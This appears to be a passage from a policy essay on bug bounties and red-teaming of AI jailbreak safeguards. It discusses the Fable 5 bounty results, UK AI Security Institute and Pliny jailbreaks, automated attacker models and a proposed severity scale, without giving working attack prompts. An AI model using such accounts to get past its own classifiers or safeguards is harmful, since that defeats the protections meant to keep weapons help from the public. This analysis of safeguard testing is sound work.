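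A bounty also tests only safeguards that are switched on. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). This gap in coverage involved no jailbreak, so even a perfect bounty on the classifiers would have missed it.

### The test case of Claude Fable 5

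Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the generally available version of a more capable model, Mythos 5, and adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic said a bounty run with Gray Swan had produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours.

Those hours tested only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the result is not evidence of whether the model's biological and chemical safeguards would hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the bounty's tasks as offensive cyber tasks, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware.

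Most of the effort went into attacking Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. Participants in the public part made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, averaging some 36 seconds each, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A smaller private group made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none succeeded. Anthropic listed several weaknesses in this evidence: participants had no programming access for automated attacks, could not rewind a conversation after a block, and in the private part had little time.

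The UK AI Security Institute got further in less time. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still modifying the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using these times to measure Fable 5's robustness, because its testing window was short and it was adapting its methods to a new kind of task.

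Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. It said that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general, public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers to produce truly dangerous content.

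The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny counted getting past a refusal, while Anthropic required meaningful help with something dangerous. Screenshots of selected answers could not settle the dispute because Pliny had no fixed set of questions and no grader. Anthropic's rebuttal has a similar weakness because outsiders can't inspect the usage data the company reviewed.

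On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, which was again about cybersecurity and was narrow in scope. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

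Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create Microsoft's bug bounties, disputed that the technique was a jailbreak at all, according to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was less forgiving of the model's cyber restriction, writing that it "was bypassed within days".

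The government's own reasoning is harder to assess because its letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said at first that it had received only verbal evidence. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

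The "no universal jailbreak" result did little to help Anthropic in this dispute. Even if true, it didn't address the government's concern about one particular thing the model had done.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July, it published a draft scale, developed with industry partners, for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores on four axes to get its level, which they may then raise but not lower.

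The draft does not cover biology or chemistry. Its axes do have rough counterparts in the biological bounties, though:

| Axis | What raises the score | Nearest counterpart in the biological bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets far beyond existing tools | Rubric grading, which compares the answer with an unguarded model's |
| Breadth | One technique works on many tasks | The number of target questions answered |
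| Ease of weaponization | The attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | OpenAI's requirement of a single prompt |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | The hours needed to find it |

The most important difference is in the first row. A jailbroken answer passes the rubric if it matches the unguarded model's answer, even when that answer repeats a textbook. On Anthropic's scale, the same answer would provide no capability gain, and the scoring would stop at level 0.

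Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. This makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak adds, but the score can fall without anyone becoming safer. If a freely available model could give dangerous biological help, a jailbreak that got the same help from a guarded model would look less severe.

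The draft also partly supports the government's side of the Fable dispute, because assessors may raise the level if a specific output is severe enough, even if the technique that produced it is narrow. A biological version would need the same exception, since one complete and usable plan could matter more than adequate answers to eight questions.

By September, Anthropic had adopted the new severity terms, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak". The card's example of a critical-severity jailbreak is universal and also easy to discover and weaponize, on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities, so a universal jailbreak that took a specialist months to find might not qualify.

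### Secrecy

The argument for non-disclosure agreements is that a published universal jailbreak is available to everyone, including people who want a weapon. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its scale. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for a more open system, with standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs that legally protect researchers who act in good faith, and a way to share reports with everyone affected. One of their reasons is that jailbreaks can transfer between companies' models. A researcher bound by a strict agreement with one company may be unable to warn the others about such an attack.

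Legal protection matters most for people outside the bounties. Someone who tests a model's biological safeguards without an invitation may lose their account, because the monitoring system can't distinguish them from an attacker. But a broad promise of protection would also give real attackers an excuse. Registering researchers before they start would reduce this problem, but would bring back some of the vetting that an open system is meant to avoid.

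Sharing attack details also creates a collection worth stealing. The companies have a good case for keeping biology prompts and answers confidential, but a much weaker one for withholding the programs' results. Figures on how many people took part and how many jailbreaks they found, like those Anthropic has published, would not help anyone repeat an attack.

Independent testers can also check a fix without the public seeing the attack. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. This helps the government, but other researchers would still have to trust its summary.

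### Pay

Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI raised the top reward in its ordinary security bounty to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in November 2026. That is more than three times the $50,000 it offers for a universal biological jailbreak. If OpenAI believes such a jailbreak could contribute to a catastrophe, the harm at stake does not easily explain the smaller prize.

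The $172,000 for security flaws is a ceiling for exceptional cases, while $50,000 is the stated prize for any qualifying jailbreak. Companies also have reason to pay more for security flaws because they compete with criminals and governments to buy them, and a biological jailbreak may have fewer buyers. But a prize is also meant to attract effort, and whether it does depends on how it compares with the work required.

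Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of higher rewards in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, using data from Google's bounty program. In July 2024, Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for the most serious category of bugs. The program then received more high-value reports, partly because experienced researchers shifted their attention and partly because skilled newcomers joined. This is good evidence that higher pay attracts better attackers in software security. It may apply less well to universal jailbreaks, because a researcher can report many bugs of varying severity but may work for months on a jailbreak and earn nothing.

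The hourly value of a prize also falls as safeguards improve. A $50,000 prize comes to $500 an hour if a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find on average, but only $50 an hour if it takes 1,000, with a high chance of no payment at all. The people a company most wants to attract can usually earn more than that elsewhere. A program with a fixed prize can therefore find no universal jailbreak because skilled people have stopped trying.

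Anthropic ran into this problem with the private Fable bounty. None of the 2,000 submissions had succeeded, and the company continued the work as red-teaming paid by the hour, citing the difficulty and its "desire to keep participants engaged".

### Hired, government and automated attackers

Hired testers can receive more access than a company would give to hundreds of bounty participants. Four private organizations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its release, using grading criteria for both biological and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch but does not say how many there were or how many concerned biology.

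The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and often developed universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in only hours. These results show how much faster attackers can work when they have expert knowledge and can see the defenses, but they are not evidence that the biological safeguards are equally weak.

Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common AI processor, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Using this jailbreak, the model completed 83% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10% with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. The final result applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had designed the fixes to stop.

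Anthropic tested its cyber safeguards by attacking them with a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that had no refusal training. The attacker was allowed up to 400 moves per task and, unlike the bounty's human participants, could rewind after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks and Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57%. Tests like this are easy to repeat for every new model, so they can reveal a decline in the safeguards that a yearly bounty would miss. But they can find only the kinds of attack that the attacking model can generate.

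Hired testers also try attacks that a bounty's rules may exclude. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, it produced a working exploit by combining material that Fable 5.1 is allowed to provide with work by a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. OpenAI's biological bounty would not pay for this kind of attack, because no single prompt gets prohibited answers from the protected model.

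### The hazard of the bounties themselves

A successful participant in a biological bounty gets detailed answers to questions chosen because they are dangerous or close to something dangerous. Participants also get better at attacking safeguards, and they keep that skill after the program ends.

In *AI Safety Bounties*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) thought such programs worth trying but doubted that they would stay beneficial as AI grows more capable, since the risk of accidents and the spread of harmful knowledge might at some point outweigh the benefits. Levermore favored a program in which a third party defines the dangerous capabilities and rewards people for showing that a model has them.

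Biosecurity specialists have a more general version of this worry. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue that information is increasingly a bigger security concern in biology than physical materials, and that existing security practices handle it poorly. Bounty participants can still remember a model's answers after the company revokes their access.

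The main reply is that bounties add little to an existing danger. People like Pliny attack new models within days of release without pay from the companies, and a bounty gives some of them a reason to report what they find. In Anthropic's small trial, people using a jailbroken model planned no better than people with internet search. Both points are weaker for future models, whose answers may be much more useful than anything online.

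Choosing questions carefully can further reduce the hazard. For the Fable bounty, Anthropic used cyber tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability. Successful attackers therefore also gained little they could not get elsewhere. A biological bounty could likewise use questions that public models already answer.

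The drawback of safer questions is that a company could dismiss a successful attack as harmless, much as Anthropic dismissed the Amazon report because other models could do the same. Proving that an attack gives real help with a weapon requires questions whose answers would provide that help. Those questions are better suited to a few government or hired specialists, who can work under stricter security than several hundred bounty participants. A bounty with safer questions can still measure how broadly an attack works.
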